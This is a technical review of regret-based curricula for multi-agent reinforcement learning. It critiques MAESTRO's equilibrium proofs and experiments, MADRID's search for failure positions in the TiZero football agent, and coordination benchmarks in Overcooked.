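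The corollary also fails in the two-level game. When the student can see the level, its regret-equilibrium policy is p = 0.6 on A and p = 0.4 on B, the reverse of the Nash policies, and it secures −0.2 on each level instead of 0.2. When the student can't see the level, it settles on p = 0.5, which fits the theorem, although the co-players the teacher picks are not best responses.

Step 5 does hold if, on each level, the best possible return is the same against every opponent that follows a fixed plan. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition because any fixed move can be beaten for a return of 1. LaserTag may come close, since a win is worth 1 against any opponent, but the exceptions are discounting and levels where one player starts at a disadvantage. Car racing does not meet the condition, because a student can earn a much higher return against a slow car than against a fast one. Samvelyan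 repeats the theorem, the corollary and both proofs in his 2024 thesis, including step 5.

### The guarantee that remains

Steps 1 and 2 imply that the student is a minimax-regret policy. Let R be its average regret under the teacher's distribution. The student's regret on any pair is at most R, because otherwise the teacher would use that pair more. Every other policy has an average regret of at least R on the same distribution, because the student already earns as much there as any policy can. Any such policy therefore has a regret of at least R on some pair.

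This argument doesn't require the underlying game to be zero-sum or to have exactly two players. The only zero-sum contest in it is between the student and the teacher, over regret. It would therefore also apply to racing and cooperative games.

In the game with the risky action, the minimax-regret policy's regret is at most 0.91, while the Nash policy has a regret of 10 against an opponent that plays action 2. A designer who expects competent opponents should still prefer the Nash policy. Minimax regret makes more sense if opponents may blunder and failing to take advantage would matter a lot.

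### Does training reach an equilibrium?

Samvelyan and colleagues leave the conditions for MAESTRO's convergence as a question for future work. MAESTRO's rule for choosing co-players makes that question harder to answer. At equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, the teacher has to use each move equally often. MAESTRO concentrates on one opponent at a time, so the student trains mostly against one move until another has a higher estimated regret. The average over a long run might come close to the equal mix, but the final student is the latest policy, which may have adapted to the latest opponent.

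For a single player, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give a procedure with a proof of convergence. They argue that the older analysis of PAIRED, which treats the student as choosing from a finite list of deterministic policies, doesn't describe the training of neural networks. Their teacher has no network. It starts with a fixed list of levels and keeps a probability for each. At every update:

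1. The student trains on levels drawn with those probabilities.
2. The teacher scores every level on the list.
3. The teacher shifts probability towards levels with high scores, using a much larger step size than the student.

The teacher maximises the average score plus a bonus of α times the entropy of its distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. This gives the teacher exactly one best distribution for each student policy. Ignoring a small minimum probability for every level, each level's probability is proportional to exp(score/α). With α = 0.1 and two levels whose regrets are 0.6 and 0.4, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, whereas without the bonus the first level would get all the probability.

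The theorem of Monette and colleagues assumes a finite list of levels, episodes of limited length, bounded rewards, and a policy that changes smoothly with the network's weights and gives every action some minimum probability. Under these conditions, the procedure reaches a nearly stationary policy at some point in training, meaning that small changes to the weights would barely reduce the most regret the teacher can cause. This policy need not be the last one of the run, nor a minimax-regret policy, since a very different set of weights might do much better. The bound on the number of updates contains a term that grows sixteenfold each time the tolerance is halved.

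The practical version differs from the algorithm analyzed in the theorem. It uses a standard training algorithm instead of the simple gradient step, usually replaces levels during training, and often scores levels by learnability, for which the paper gives no convergence proof. It beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks.

The proof carries over to pairs in the limited case where the levels and co-players come from fixed lists and the co-players are frozen. The student can treat a frozen co-player as part of the level, like a moving obstacle, so the pairs form a longer list of single-player levels. But with five co-players and 1,000 levels for each, the teacher would have to score 5,000 pairs at every update, whereas MAESTRO scores one pair per episode. MAESTRO also adds new copies of the student to the list as it trains, and the proof does not cover a list that grows in response to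 the student. Monette and colleagues left the multi-agent version of one benchmark out of their tests because it brings further optimisation difficulties.

### Do past copies stand in for an informed opponent?

The theorem lets the teacher choose any co-player policy, but MAESTRO's teacher can choose only from frozen copies of the student. Each copy stops learning when it enters the population, before its buffer contains any levels, so it never trains against later versions of the student. It also has the same restricted view as the student, which in LaserTag is a 5 × 5 area of the grid. The algorithm therefore does not match Samvelyan and colleagues' argument that each co-player is "effectively omniscient" because it has co-evolved for maximal performance against the student on the levels in its buffer.

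The teacher can make up for part of this by matching copies to levels. In the two-level game, suppose one copy always plays action 1 and another always plays action 2. The teacher can then reproduce the informed opponent's moves exactly by using the second copy on A and the first on B, although neither copy knows the level. Matching cannot do this if the only copy plays each action half the time on both levels. The student would then earn 0.25 on average whatever the value of p, and might settle on a policy that an informed opponent could exploit badly.

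Matching an informed opponent on real levels would take far more than two policies. In a LaserTag maze, such an opponent would know every corridor and could plan an ambush from the first step. With about five copies of the student to choose from, the teacher can pick the one whose behaviour best suits the maze, but none of them can plan around walls it hasn't seen.

A guarantee that covers only the stored copies can also be very weak. If the population contained only a player that always chooses rock, a student that always chooses paper would have no regret, but it would lose every game to a player that always chooses scissors. Adding copies over time is meant to fill such gaps, but the proofs don't show how many copies are enough.

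### How much do errors in the regret estimates matter?

The proofs use exact regret, but the argument for minimax regret needs only a small extension to handle estimates. If every estimate is within δ of the true regret, the teacher maximises the estimate, and the student maximises its return, then the student's worst-case regret is at most 2δ above the minimum. One δ accounts for pairs whose regret the teacher underestimates, and the other for pairs whose regret it overestimates and which it therefore uses too often.

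Errors of 0.1 in the regret estimates would weaken the guarantee by at most 0.2. But the bound holds only if every estimate is accurate, including those for pairs that the student has rarely played. Maximum Monte Carlo gives a score of about 0 to an opponent that the student has never beaten. In LaserTag the true regret can then be close to 2, the largest possible value, and an error that large makes the bound useless.

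### Do the test games fit the assumptions?

LaserTag is a two-player zero-sum game, but the players see only part of the grid, so the corollary can't apply to it. Theorem 1 could still apply if step 5 holds.

The racing game fits neither result, since it is also partially observable and isn't zero-sum. The second car to reach a tile earns half as much as the first, so if one car leads all the way and the other follows close behind, they earn about 1,000 and 500. If the leader instead pushes its rival off the track at the start and drives on alone, it still earns about 1,000, but the rival earns almost nothing. The opponent that is worst for the student can therefore differ from the one that earns the most for itself, but the proof assumes they are the same. For racing, the equilibrium theory gives only the minimax-regret guarantee.

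### Training that stalls on irreducible regret

A student with a minimax-regret policy may still play badly on most levels. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) call this problem "regret stagnation" in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their main example has two T-shaped mazes that the student can't tell apart, one with the goal on the left and one with it on the right. A correct turn earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, so the student can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1. The game also contains ordinary mazes where the maximum reward is 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, where the student has nothing left to learn. The student satisfies the minimax-regret criterion even if it can't solve any of the ordinary mazes.

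Beukman and colleagues tested this with the robust variant of Prioritized Level Replay, using exact regret so that estimation errors could not explain the result. The student trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another game, the student had to find the right one of 64 levers. It could see the answer on some levels, while on others the answer was hidden and the rewards were ten times as large. Random guessing on a hidden level gives a regret of about 19.7, while regret on a visible level is at most 2. The student trained almost exclusively on hidden levels and failed even on visible ones.

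Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains a minimax-regret policy in the usual way. It then fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher used, and runs the same game on the remaining levels. Each further stage keeps what the earlier ones fixed. At convergence, the final policy is still minimax-regret, and no stage can raise the worst-case regret on the levels that remain. In the lever game, ReMiDi matched the baseline at guessing on hidden levels and solved the visible ones perfectly.

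Like the MAESTRO proofs, this guarantee assumes that each stage reaches equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to have irreducible regret, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level.

With co-players this is much less likely, because different opponents call for different replies. Rock-paper-scissors has an irreducible regret of 1, even though it has a single level with no hidden walls or goals. In a longer game the student may recognise an opponent from its early moves and adapt, but it still has to act before it has seen them. Suppose a game has one level that amounts to rock-paper-scissors, and many others where regret never exceeds 0.9. At equilibrium the teacher uses only the first. The student could lose every game on the other levels without violating either the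 minimax-regret guarantee or Corollary 1, which covers only levels that the teacher uses. MAESTRO's minimum probability for each co-player doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to opponents, and levels with lower regret still drop out of a full buffer.

ReMiDi's definition extends to pairs of levels and co-players if the co-players are frozen, since each pair again counts as one level. It would help with other levels that the student can tell apart from the first, but would do little for other opponents on the same level. Trained policies usually choose moves partly at random and give every move some small probability, so almost anything one opponent does, another might do too. Once ReMiDi has fixed the student's behaviour against one opponent, that behaviour is also fixed against all the others on that level.

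## How MAESTRO agents fared against unseen opponents on unseen levels

MAESTRO's guarantees hold only at equilibrium, and no one has proved that training reaches it, so the evidence for the method is mostly experimental. Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents in two competitive games and matched them against agents from six other methods, on levels neither side had trained on. MAESTRO's agents did best in both games, though their lead in LaserTag was small. None of the opponents had been trained to exploit MAESTRO's agents.

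### The two games

| | LaserTag | MultiCarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| What a player sees | The 5 × 5 squares in front of it | A colour image of 96 × 96 pixels, from above, that follows its own car |
| Actions | Turn left, turn right, move forward, shoot, do nothing | Accelerate, brake and steer, each by a continuous amount |
| Reward | 1 for hitting the opponent, −1 for taking a hit | 1,000/n for reaching one of the n tiles of track first, 500/n for reaching it second, −0.1 per time step |
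| End of an episode | A hit, or time running out with no reward for either player | The cars have covered every tile between them, or one car leaves the map |
| Training levels | Square grids with sides of 5 to 15 and walls on up to 50% of the squares | Closed curves shaped by 12 random control points |
| Test levels | 13 hand-made layouts | 21 real race tracks |
| Training runs per method | 10, of about 7 days each | 5, of about 15 days each |

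A LaserTag player has to find its opponent in a maze while seeing very little of the maze, so its network includes a memory of earlier observations. The test layouts include open arenas, corridors, ruins, mazes and a grid of sixteen rooms. The training generator sometimes produces levels where walls completely separate the two players. Domain randomisation still trains on these levels, whereas a regret-based teacher should drop them.

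In the racing game, each driver sees the last four images and has no other memory. The cars can block and ram each other, and some MAESTRO drivers learned to force their opponents off the road. During training, drivers lost points for driving on grass or backwards, and an episode ended early if a car stayed on the grass too long. The car with the higher return wins the race, so a driver can win without being the first to complete the lap. The test tracks include Monaco, Spain and Laguna Seca. Most come from the Formula 1 benchmark that Jiang and colleagues had used for single drivers.

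### The six rival methods

Each of the six rival methods combines one way of choosing levels with one way of choosing opponents. Levels come from either domain randomisation or the robust variant of Prioritized Level Replay, and opponents come from self-play, fictitious self-play or prioritised fictitious self-play. All six methods train the student with the same learning algorithm as MAESTRO.

The prioritised version weights opponents by (1 − x)², where x is the student's win rate over the last 128 games. If the student won all its first games against an opponent, the weight would drop to zero and the two would never meet again, so Samvelyan and colleagues added a small constant to every probability.

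The most informative baseline is level replay with prioritised fictitious self-play, because it already has separate curricula for levels and opponents. Unlike MAESTRO, it keeps all its levels in one buffer, whichever opponent the student met on them, and chooses opponents by win rate instead of estimated regret. MAESTRO has to beat this method to show that selecting levels and opponents jointly is worthwhile.

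Every agent trained for the same number of policy updates, 40,000 in LaserTag and 4,500 in racing. Methods with level replay, including MAESTRO, play about half their games only to score new levels, so if the count covers only updates that changed the policy, they played roughly twice as many games as methods with domain randomisation. The extra games could matter where simulation is slow, but they give MAESTRO no advantage over the three rivals that also use replay.

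### The tournament

To compare two methods, Samvelyan and colleagues paired every training run of one with every run of the other and played five episodes per pair on each test level. Each comparison therefore took 6,500 games in LaserTag (10 × 10 pairs, 13 levels, five episodes) and 2,625 races in the racing environment (5 × 5 pairs, 21 tracks, five episodes). A method's round-robin return is its average return against all its rivals.

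The number of games makes the comparison look more precise than it is. Each method's LaserTag games come from only 10 trained agents, and its races from only five. If one of those five turned out badly by chance, running thousands more races would not correct for it. Training more agents would have added to an already large amount of computing time. Each of the seven methods had 10 LaserTag runs of about 7 days and five racing runs of about 15 days, which add up to roughly 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

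MAESTRO had the highest round-robin return in LaserTag. Plain self-play methods led early in training, which Samvelyan and colleagues attribute to more frequent policy updates, but MAESTRO soon overtook them. The paper gives the results only as plots, whose scales show that the final margin was narrow. For the average over all 13 levels, the axis labels run from −0.10 to 0.10. If every game ends with a hit and later rewards are not discounted, a return of 0.1 means winning 55% of games and losing 45%. Differences on single levels were somewhat larger, with labels from −0.3 to 0.2 for one of the corridors.

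In racing, MAESTRO beat each of the six rivals across the 21 tracks and spent less time on the grass. The methods with level replay also did better than those with domain randomisation, so part of the benefit came from choosing better tracks, which does not require a joint curriculum.

None of the drivers was very good, however. The axis labels for average round-robin return stop at 400 and are 100 apart, so even the best method averaged less than 500. Two equal cars that complete a lap side by side would earn about 750 each before the time penalty. Returns below 500 suggest that cars often failed to cover the track or took a very long time to do so, which is not surprising because these tracks are much harder than the random training loops. A method could therefore win largely by teaching its drivers to stay on the road, and skill against an opponent may have mattered less than the game's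 name suggests.

The tournament results also don't clearly separate robustness from general skill. An agent that aims better or navigates mazes faster will beat most opponents, familiar or not. Single-player evaluations avoid part of this problem because a maze has a fixed difficulty, whereas each method's score in the tournament depends on which other methods take part. Adding two weak rivals that lose mainly to MAESTRO would raise MAESTRO's average without making its agents any more robust.

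### Against specialists

Samvelyan and colleagues then gave the opponents an advantage. They trained each specialist agent on a single fixed test level, for the same number of updates, and matched it against MAESTRO agents that had never seen that level. They did this for four LaserTag levels (an empty arena, a corridor, four rooms and ruins) and for the British, Belgian and Spanish tracks.

On average, the MAESTRO agents won in both games. The LaserTag plot's scale reaches at least 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the final tournament, so the specialists were probably easier to beat than agents from the rival methods. In racing, MAESTRO's average win rate was below 70%, so a specialist still won a fair share of races on its home track.

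One possible reason the specialist did worse on the only level it trained on is that it learned to beat a narrow range of opponents and could not handle anyone who played differently. Another is that it never learned the game properly. In LaserTag, a beginner earns a reward only when somebody scores a hit, which may hardly ever happen on a large map. A MAESTRO student can learn the basics on small grids, where players meet often, and use them on larger ones later.

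Samvelyan and colleagues mention that their approach might help with both overfitting to opponents and exploration, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A follow-up could train a specialist on its one level against MAESTRO's whole population. If it then beat the MAESTRO agent, its earlier weakness would have come from too little variety in its opponents. A longer training run would help test the exploration explanation, since the equal number of updates may have been too few for an untrained agent learning on only one difficult map.

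### Which part of MAESTRO helped?

The ablation study changes only how MAESTRO chooses its co-player. MAESTRO-R draws each co-player with equal probability, while MAESTRO-P uses the win-rate weighting of prioritised fictitious self-play. Both keep a separate level buffer for each co-player. The original MAESTRO learned faster than both variants and beat them over 10 training runs on the 13 LaserTag levels. The labels on these plots run from −0.2 to 0.2, so the differences were again moderate. The ablation did not cover the racing game.

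This comparison is better evidence for the selection rule than the tournament is, because only the rule changes. But the rule both ranks opponents by estimated regret and gives the top-ranked one more than 90% of the games, while MAESTRO-P ranks by win rate and spreads the games much more evenly. The advantage might therefore come from concentrating on one opponent at a time, however the opponents are ranked. A variant that gave 90% of games to the opponent with the lowest win rate would settle this. The question matters in LaserTag, where regret and win rate often rank the opponents in the same order.

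The published ablation also doesn't show how much of the final performance depends on separate buffers, because it compares each variant only with the full method. Matching MAESTRO-P against level replay with prioritised fictitious self-play could measure this, since both weight opponents by win rate and differ mainly in whether the buffers are separate or shared.

### How stronger opponents changed the levels

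Samvelyan and colleagues also tracked which levels the teacher selected during training. In LaserTag, the share of walls rose. The grids first grew, as the teacher found mazes the student could not yet navigate, then shrank once better opponents had joined the population. The replay-based baselines also came to select levels with dense walls, but their grids shrank less.

The teacher changed the average level only modestly. Random levels average 10 squares per side, with walls on 25% of squares. The plot labels for the teacher's levels run from 9 to 12 squares per side and from 24% to 34% walls. The student still trained on a wide variety of grids.

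MAESTRO's score for LaserTag levels, the student's best return so far minus the predicted return, suggests a reason for the reversal. Suppose the student has won at least once on each level, so that its best return is 1. The predicted returns here are invented:

| | Predicted return | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid, weak opponent | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Large maze, weak opponent | 0 | 1.0 |
| Small grid, strong opponent | −0.4 | 1.4 |
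| Large maze, strong opponent | 0 | 1.0 |

The student easily beats a weak opponent on a small grid, so the teacher chooses the large maze, where the players seldom find each other and most games end without a hit. A strong opponent beats the student on the small grid, which lowers the prediction below zero and raises the score above 1. In the large maze, the strong opponent may not find the student either, so the score there stays the same. The teacher then chooses the small grid, using the same rule as before.

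Samvelyan and colleagues give a similar explanation, that small, crowded grids still make the student navigate but also force it to deal with its opponent early and often. The experiment does not prove that better opponents caused the shift to these grids, because the student was improving at the same time. One could check by freezing the population halfway through a run and seeing whether the grids still shrink. The comparison with level replay and self-play gives a partial answer, because the opponent also improves throughout that method's training, yet the grids shrink less. Stronger opponents alone therefore do not produce the whole effect.

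Something similar happened on the race tracks. MAESTRO and the replay-based baselines all tended to select tracks with many inward bends and a large enclosed area. Only MAESTRO also gradually reduced amplitude, the paper's measure of how strongly the track winds. Gentler bends may leave more stretches where two cars can compete for position without both sliding off. The labels for amplitude run from 0.10 to 0.18, a wide range for an average, while those for inward bends run only from 0.485 to 0.505.

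Levels also influence the opponents, though the paper doesn't measure this. Every new opponent is a copy of the student, so a student that has practised mostly on small, crowded grids adds an opponent that specialises in close fighting to the population. That opponent then gets its own buffer of levels, and those with the highest regret against it may again be small and crowded. This could help the student refine a skill or it could narrow the population, and average grid size isn't enough to tell which happened.

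### The map of regret

Samvelyan and colleagues mapped estimated regret for the two games across 16 random levels and every member of the population. As in their made-up example, the pair picked by averages had lower estimated regret than the highest pair on the map.

Joint selection takes the highest cell in the table, so its value cannot be lower than that of the cell where the best row crosses the best column. At worst, the two are the same cell. Only the size of the gap between them is therefore informative, and noise makes that gap larger.

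The size of this increase depends on the noise. In a map of five opponents and 16 levels, about the size of the LaserTag map, all 80 pairs might have the same true regret. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the 80 estimates will be about 0.24 above the true value on average. The estimate for the pair picked by averages will also be too high, but only by about 0.11. The map would therefore show a gap of roughly 0.13 in favour of joint selection, even though the true gap is zero.

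A simple way around this is to use one batch of games to pick the two pairs and a fresh batch to measure them. Errors in the second batch are independent of the selection, so the pair that looked hardest can come out lower, and an average gap near zero would count against joint selection. The fresh batch would correct for luck in the first, but real regret estimates also have errors that more games will not remove.

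The map also shows the student only at the end of training, after the teacher has spent the whole run selecting for high regret and the student has trained to reduce it. A small gap at that point might mean that joint selection had worked. Maps from several points in the run, for both MAESTRO and a baseline with separate curricula, would better show whether MAESTRO found pairs of levels and co-players that the baseline missed.

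### Opponents that look for weaknesses

The tournament opponents were unseen only in the sense that MAESTRO agents had not trained against them. The opponents had learned on levels from the same generator, with the same learning algorithm, and half of them also used level replay. A robust agent should also hold up against opponents trained specifically to beat it. Tony Wang and colleagues trained policies that beat KataGo, a leading Go program, in more than 97% of games by tricking it into serious blunders. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* that amateur players easily defeat those same policies.

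One could test MAESTRO by freezing a trained agent and training a new opponent against it on each test level. The opponent's return would show how badly the agent can lose, which a tournament among ordinary players does not. This test would also be closer to the theory, in which the co-player knows the level and plays a best response.

The evaluation also covers only two games, which is a narrow base regardless of the opponents. Both are two-player games in which the teacher chooses among fairly simple layouts. Samvelyan and colleagues leave larger groups, cooperation and mixed motives for future work.

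### MADRID: searching for positions where a strong team fails

The 2024 paper's method, MADRID, looks for weaknesses in a trained agent by changing the level. The paper tests it on TiZero, a football agent trained for 45 days on a large cluster with self-play and a hand-crafted curriculum. TiZero had beaten earlier methods by a wide margin. It plays simulated 11-a-side matches in Google Research Football, where a separate copy of its policy controls each of the ten outfield players and the game's software controls the goalkeeper.

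A level here is a starting position, given by the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play lasts 128 time steps, against 3,000 for a full match, and stops if either side scores. MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference policies, namely 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the game's three built-in bots. It stores the worst position found so far for each reference policy and each of 160 zones of the pitch, according to where the ball starts. The search repeats these steps:

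1. Draw a stored position and its reference policy.
2. Shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Let the reference policy play from the new position against TiZero, and let TiZero play from it against itself.
4. Count 1 for a goal, −1 for conceding and 0 for neither. The estimated regret is the reference policy's average result minus TiZero's, over four repetitions.
5. Store the new position if its regret is higher than that of the position already stored for this zone and reference policy, or if the slot is empty.

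A reference policy takes over TiZero's side of the pitch and plays against TiZero, which shows what was possible from there. The antagonist in PAIRED has much the same role, but here there are 51 policies to try. If the reference policy scores in three of its four attempts and TiZero, playing against itself, scores in one of four, with no other goals, the regret estimate is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

MADRID avoids a weakness of the score MAESTRO used in LaserTag, which can rely only on the student's own best result. If TiZero never scores from a position but an old version does, MADRID detects the failure. It still misses any chance that none of the 51 policies can take, so the true regret may be higher than its estimate.

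Samvelyan and colleagues first tested TiZero on random positions, where it did slightly better on average than the reference policies, so an ordinary evaluation would have found nothing wrong. MADRID found positions with high regret all over the pitch. In about 90% of its stored positions, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero, and in about 70% of attempts the reference policy scored within the 128 steps. Most of the other attempts ended without a goal. A simpler search, which kept the worst positions but drew each new one at random, fell behind MADRID as the run went on, so making small changes to known failures was a good way to find worse ones.

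Many of TiZero's failures are easy to recognise. It passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and from some positions it shot into its own goal. Its players always sprint, which spoils their shots and makes them poor at stopping slow attackers. One such attacker walked past three defenders. Later versions of TiZero generally exposed more serious weaknesses than early ones, but the bots also exposed weaknesses by passing to better-placed teammates when TiZero kept the ball and shooting at once when it hesitated.

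The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because four repetitions are few in a game with so much chance, and a search that keeps the highest estimates tends to select lucky ones. If TiZero and the reference policy were equally good from some position, each scoring in 30% of attempts and never conceding, the estimated regret would still be 0.5 or more about 12% of the time. Fresh games from the stored positions would probably give lower regret. However, luck does not explain why TiZero sprints all the time or passes to players who are plainly offside.

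It is also unclear how much these weaknesses would affect TiZero's results in a real match. MADRID can place 20 players in arrangements that ordinary play might never produce, and a team that has learned to avoid such positions has less need to handle them well. Failures in rare situations would be more serious for a robot or a car, which can't always choose the situations it faces.

The TiZero result gives a good reason for joint curricula to search for hard combinations instead of sampling them, since the search found failures that random positions did not reveal. It does not show that regret-based training would have prevented those failures, because TiZero was not trained that way and the MADRID experiments did not include a MAESTRO agent. Samvelyan and colleagues propose training the target further on the discovered positions, which would turn the search into a curriculum, but they leave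 that for later research.

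## 2024 to early 2025: choosing level and partner in cooperative games

In a cooperative game, the two players are partners who receive the same reward, but two good players can still fail together. Suppose two cooks have to walk round a counter through a corridor one square wide. They can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. Each direction is a convention, one of several ways to coordinate that work equally well if both partners follow the same one. In self-play, the student plays with a copy of itself that always shares its convention, so it never has to learn another. If it has learned to go clockwise and meets a partner that goes anticlockwise, they block each other.

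Researchers study cooperation with unfamiliar partners in two forms. In zero-shot coordination, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues formalised in 2020, the goal is a training method whose agents, trained separately, cooperate well the first time they are paired. The usual test is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. In ad hoc teamwork, which Peter Stone and colleagues described in 2010, an agent has to work with any partner, skilled or not, without agreeing on anything beforehand.

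### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2019) introduced the most popular test game for both problems, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked with two cooks in a small grid kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which gives both of them a reward of 20. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever it is facing.

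Most studies use the same five layouts. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents by self-play on each one and then paired them in every combination:

| Layout | Main difficulty | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score after training from varied states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Two cooks get in each other's way in a tiny room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
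| Asymmetric Advantages | The cooks work in separate areas, each better placed for different jobs | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks share a narrow loop | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can reach everything, so they must hand things over a counter | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | The loop is long, and passing onions over the middle counter is faster | 163 | 59 | 140 |

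(Chao Yu and colleagues describe the onion-passing strategy in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) as efficient but far from obvious.)

In the first two layouts, agents paired with strangers scored as well as agents paired with themselves. In the other three, they scored between a third and two thirds lower. Gessler and colleagues found that most of this loss came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. A partner that moves a little differently, or puts a plate on an unusual counter, creates a situation the student has never seen, and the student may then stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

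To test this, they paired the agents at intervals during training, saved every tenth state, and started later self-play episodes from the saved states. No agent trained with another. The last column shows that the loss almost disappeared in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, agents still scored about a quarter less with strangers than in self-play, so conventions may explain some of the remaining loss. A good cross-play score in Overcooked is therefore fairly weak evidence that an agent can adapt to another convention, because the agent may only have seen more kinds of situation, which varied levels could also provide.

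The standard remedy is to train with a population of partners. Fictitious Co-Play (DJ Strouse and colleagues, 2021) first trains several agents by self-play from different random starting points, saving a copy of each early, midway and late in training. It then trains a new agent with all these frozen copies. The different starting points should produce different conventions, and the early copies serve as unskilled partners. The gain over self-play can be small. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with hard-coded cooks, planning programs and agents trained to be incompatible with one another. Across the five layouts, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 45 and plain self-play 40. Maximum Entropy Population training, which adds a reward for variety within the population, averaged 68.

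### New kitchens and new partners together

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked. Almost all vary the partner and keep the kitchen fixed, and only a handful train agents across several kitchens. The population methods are also hard to scale to more kitchens, since each new one would need its own population.

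*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark where both the kitchen and the partner can be new. Its formal setting is a decentralised under-specified partially observable Markov decision process, where "decentralised" means that each player acts on its own observations. This process has the same parts as MAESTRO's game, except that all players share one reward, R(s, a), where s is the state and a lists every player's actions. A level θ fixes the positions of the walls, pots, serving points, onion piles, dish piles and cooks.

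That gives the teacher many more ways to design a bad level than it has in a maze. A badly placed wall makes a maze longer, but a kitchen is useless if the cooks cannot reach the only pot. Ruhdorfer and colleagues left each method to avoid such kitchens on its own, and found that about a quarter of randomly generated kitchens were unsolvable.

They tested four ways of choosing levels:

- domain randomisation;
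- the robust variant of Prioritized Level Replay;
- ACCEL, which makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, such as moving a pot or removing a wall, and keeps the edited levels that also score high;
- a population version of PAIRED, with a trained level builder.

None of these includes a curriculum over partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues left out MAESTRO because its opponent selection comes from prioritised fictitious self-play, which they thought hard to adapt to cooperation. Each method had five training runs of about 400 million steps. The table gives average returns on new layouts for the best of three network designs, with the agent playing alongside itself:

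| Method | Five standard layouts | 32 further layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| Trained directly on the five standard layouts | 216.8 | – |

One soup is worth 20 points, so even the PAIRED agents averaged less than one soup per game on the standard layouts. The additional layouts were mostly mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a simple kitchen. Scores varied widely between versions, even though mirroring a kitchen doesn't change how to cook in it. PAIRED agents averaged 31.5 on the medium-sized versions and 4.7 on squeezed ones.

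Jiang and colleagues had found that replay beat PAIRED in single-player mazes, but warned that this might not hold in larger design spaces. It didn't hold in the kitchens, possibly because of how levels were scored. Replay and ACCEL both used maximum Monte Carlo, which gives a score of about zero both to an impossible kitchen and to one the student hasn't solved yet, so random search has little to filter by. But PAIRED's lead depended on using a mixture-of-experts network. With a more ordinary network, PAIRED averaged 0.5 and domain randomisation 2.8, so the experiment doesn't show that trained level builders generally work better for kitchens.

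For the partner test, Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 24 partners on each standard layout with Fictitious Co-Play, at low, medium and high skill. They paired these with the PAIRED agent, with an agent that acted at random, and with an agent trained on all five test layouts:

| Layout | Random agent | PAIRED agent | Agent trained on the test layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7 | 46 | 126 |
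| Cramped Room | 66 | 72 | 121 |
| Coordination Ring | 20 | 24 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 9 | 12 | 23 |
| Forced Coordination | 2 | 2 | 22 |

Outside Asymmetric Advantages, the PAIRED agent was hardly more useful than an agent that acted at random. In Cramped Room, it averaged 72 with the trained partners, while the random agent scored 66 because its partner did the cooking. An agent that stood still scored only 21, probably because it was in the way. The PAIRED agent averaged 9 when it played with its own copy. A return in a cooperative game thus depends on the partner's skill as well as the student's, which matters when a teacher uses returns to choose what the student practises.

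### Selecting the lowest return

In 2025, You and colleagues adapted MAESTRO to Overcooked after all. They kept its frozen copies of the student and its separate level buffer for each copy, but replaced estimated regret with the return that the student and partner achieve together. The teacher looks for the partner whose buffer contains the lowest return:

co-player = the π′ in the population with the smallest value of [ min Return(θ, π′) over the levels θ in the buffer of π′ ].

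Each buffer keeps the K levels with the lowest returns. When the teacher replays a level, it draws from that partner's buffer by score and staleness, as MAESTRO does, with probability

P(θᵢ) = (1 − ρ) × P_S(θᵢ) + ρ × P_C(θᵢ),

where P_C is the staleness part and ρ is its share. P_S depends on the score Sᵢ, the return averaged over the T steps of the episode:

Sᵢ = (1/T) × the sum over steps of Returnₜ(θᵢ, π′)

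P_S(θᵢ) = rank(Sᵢ)^(1/β) / the sum over all stored levels j of rank(Sⱼ)^(1/β).

The printed formula favours low returns only if the level with the lowest return has the largest rank number. Prioritized Level Replay instead uses 1/rank, which makes the first-ranked level the most likely to be drawn. With 1,000 stored levels and β = 0.3, the value You and colleagues list for their replay baseline, the printed formula gives the highest-priority level about 0.4% of the score-based sampling probability, while 1/rank would give it 87%. If the code follows the printed formula, their student trained on a much wider range of kitchens than the LaserTag student did.

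The rule for partners can't rank partners whose buffers each contain a kitchen where the pair served no soup. They all tie for the lowest possible return, zero, unless the score also counts the small training rewards for handling onions and dishes.

You et al. generated 6,000 training kitchens of 7 × 5 squares. The generator places pots, onions, dishes and serving points at random, discards duplicates, adds the two cooks and removes any object they can't reach. It then keeps only the kitchens where A\*, a standard path-finding algorithm, finds paths to the remaining objects.

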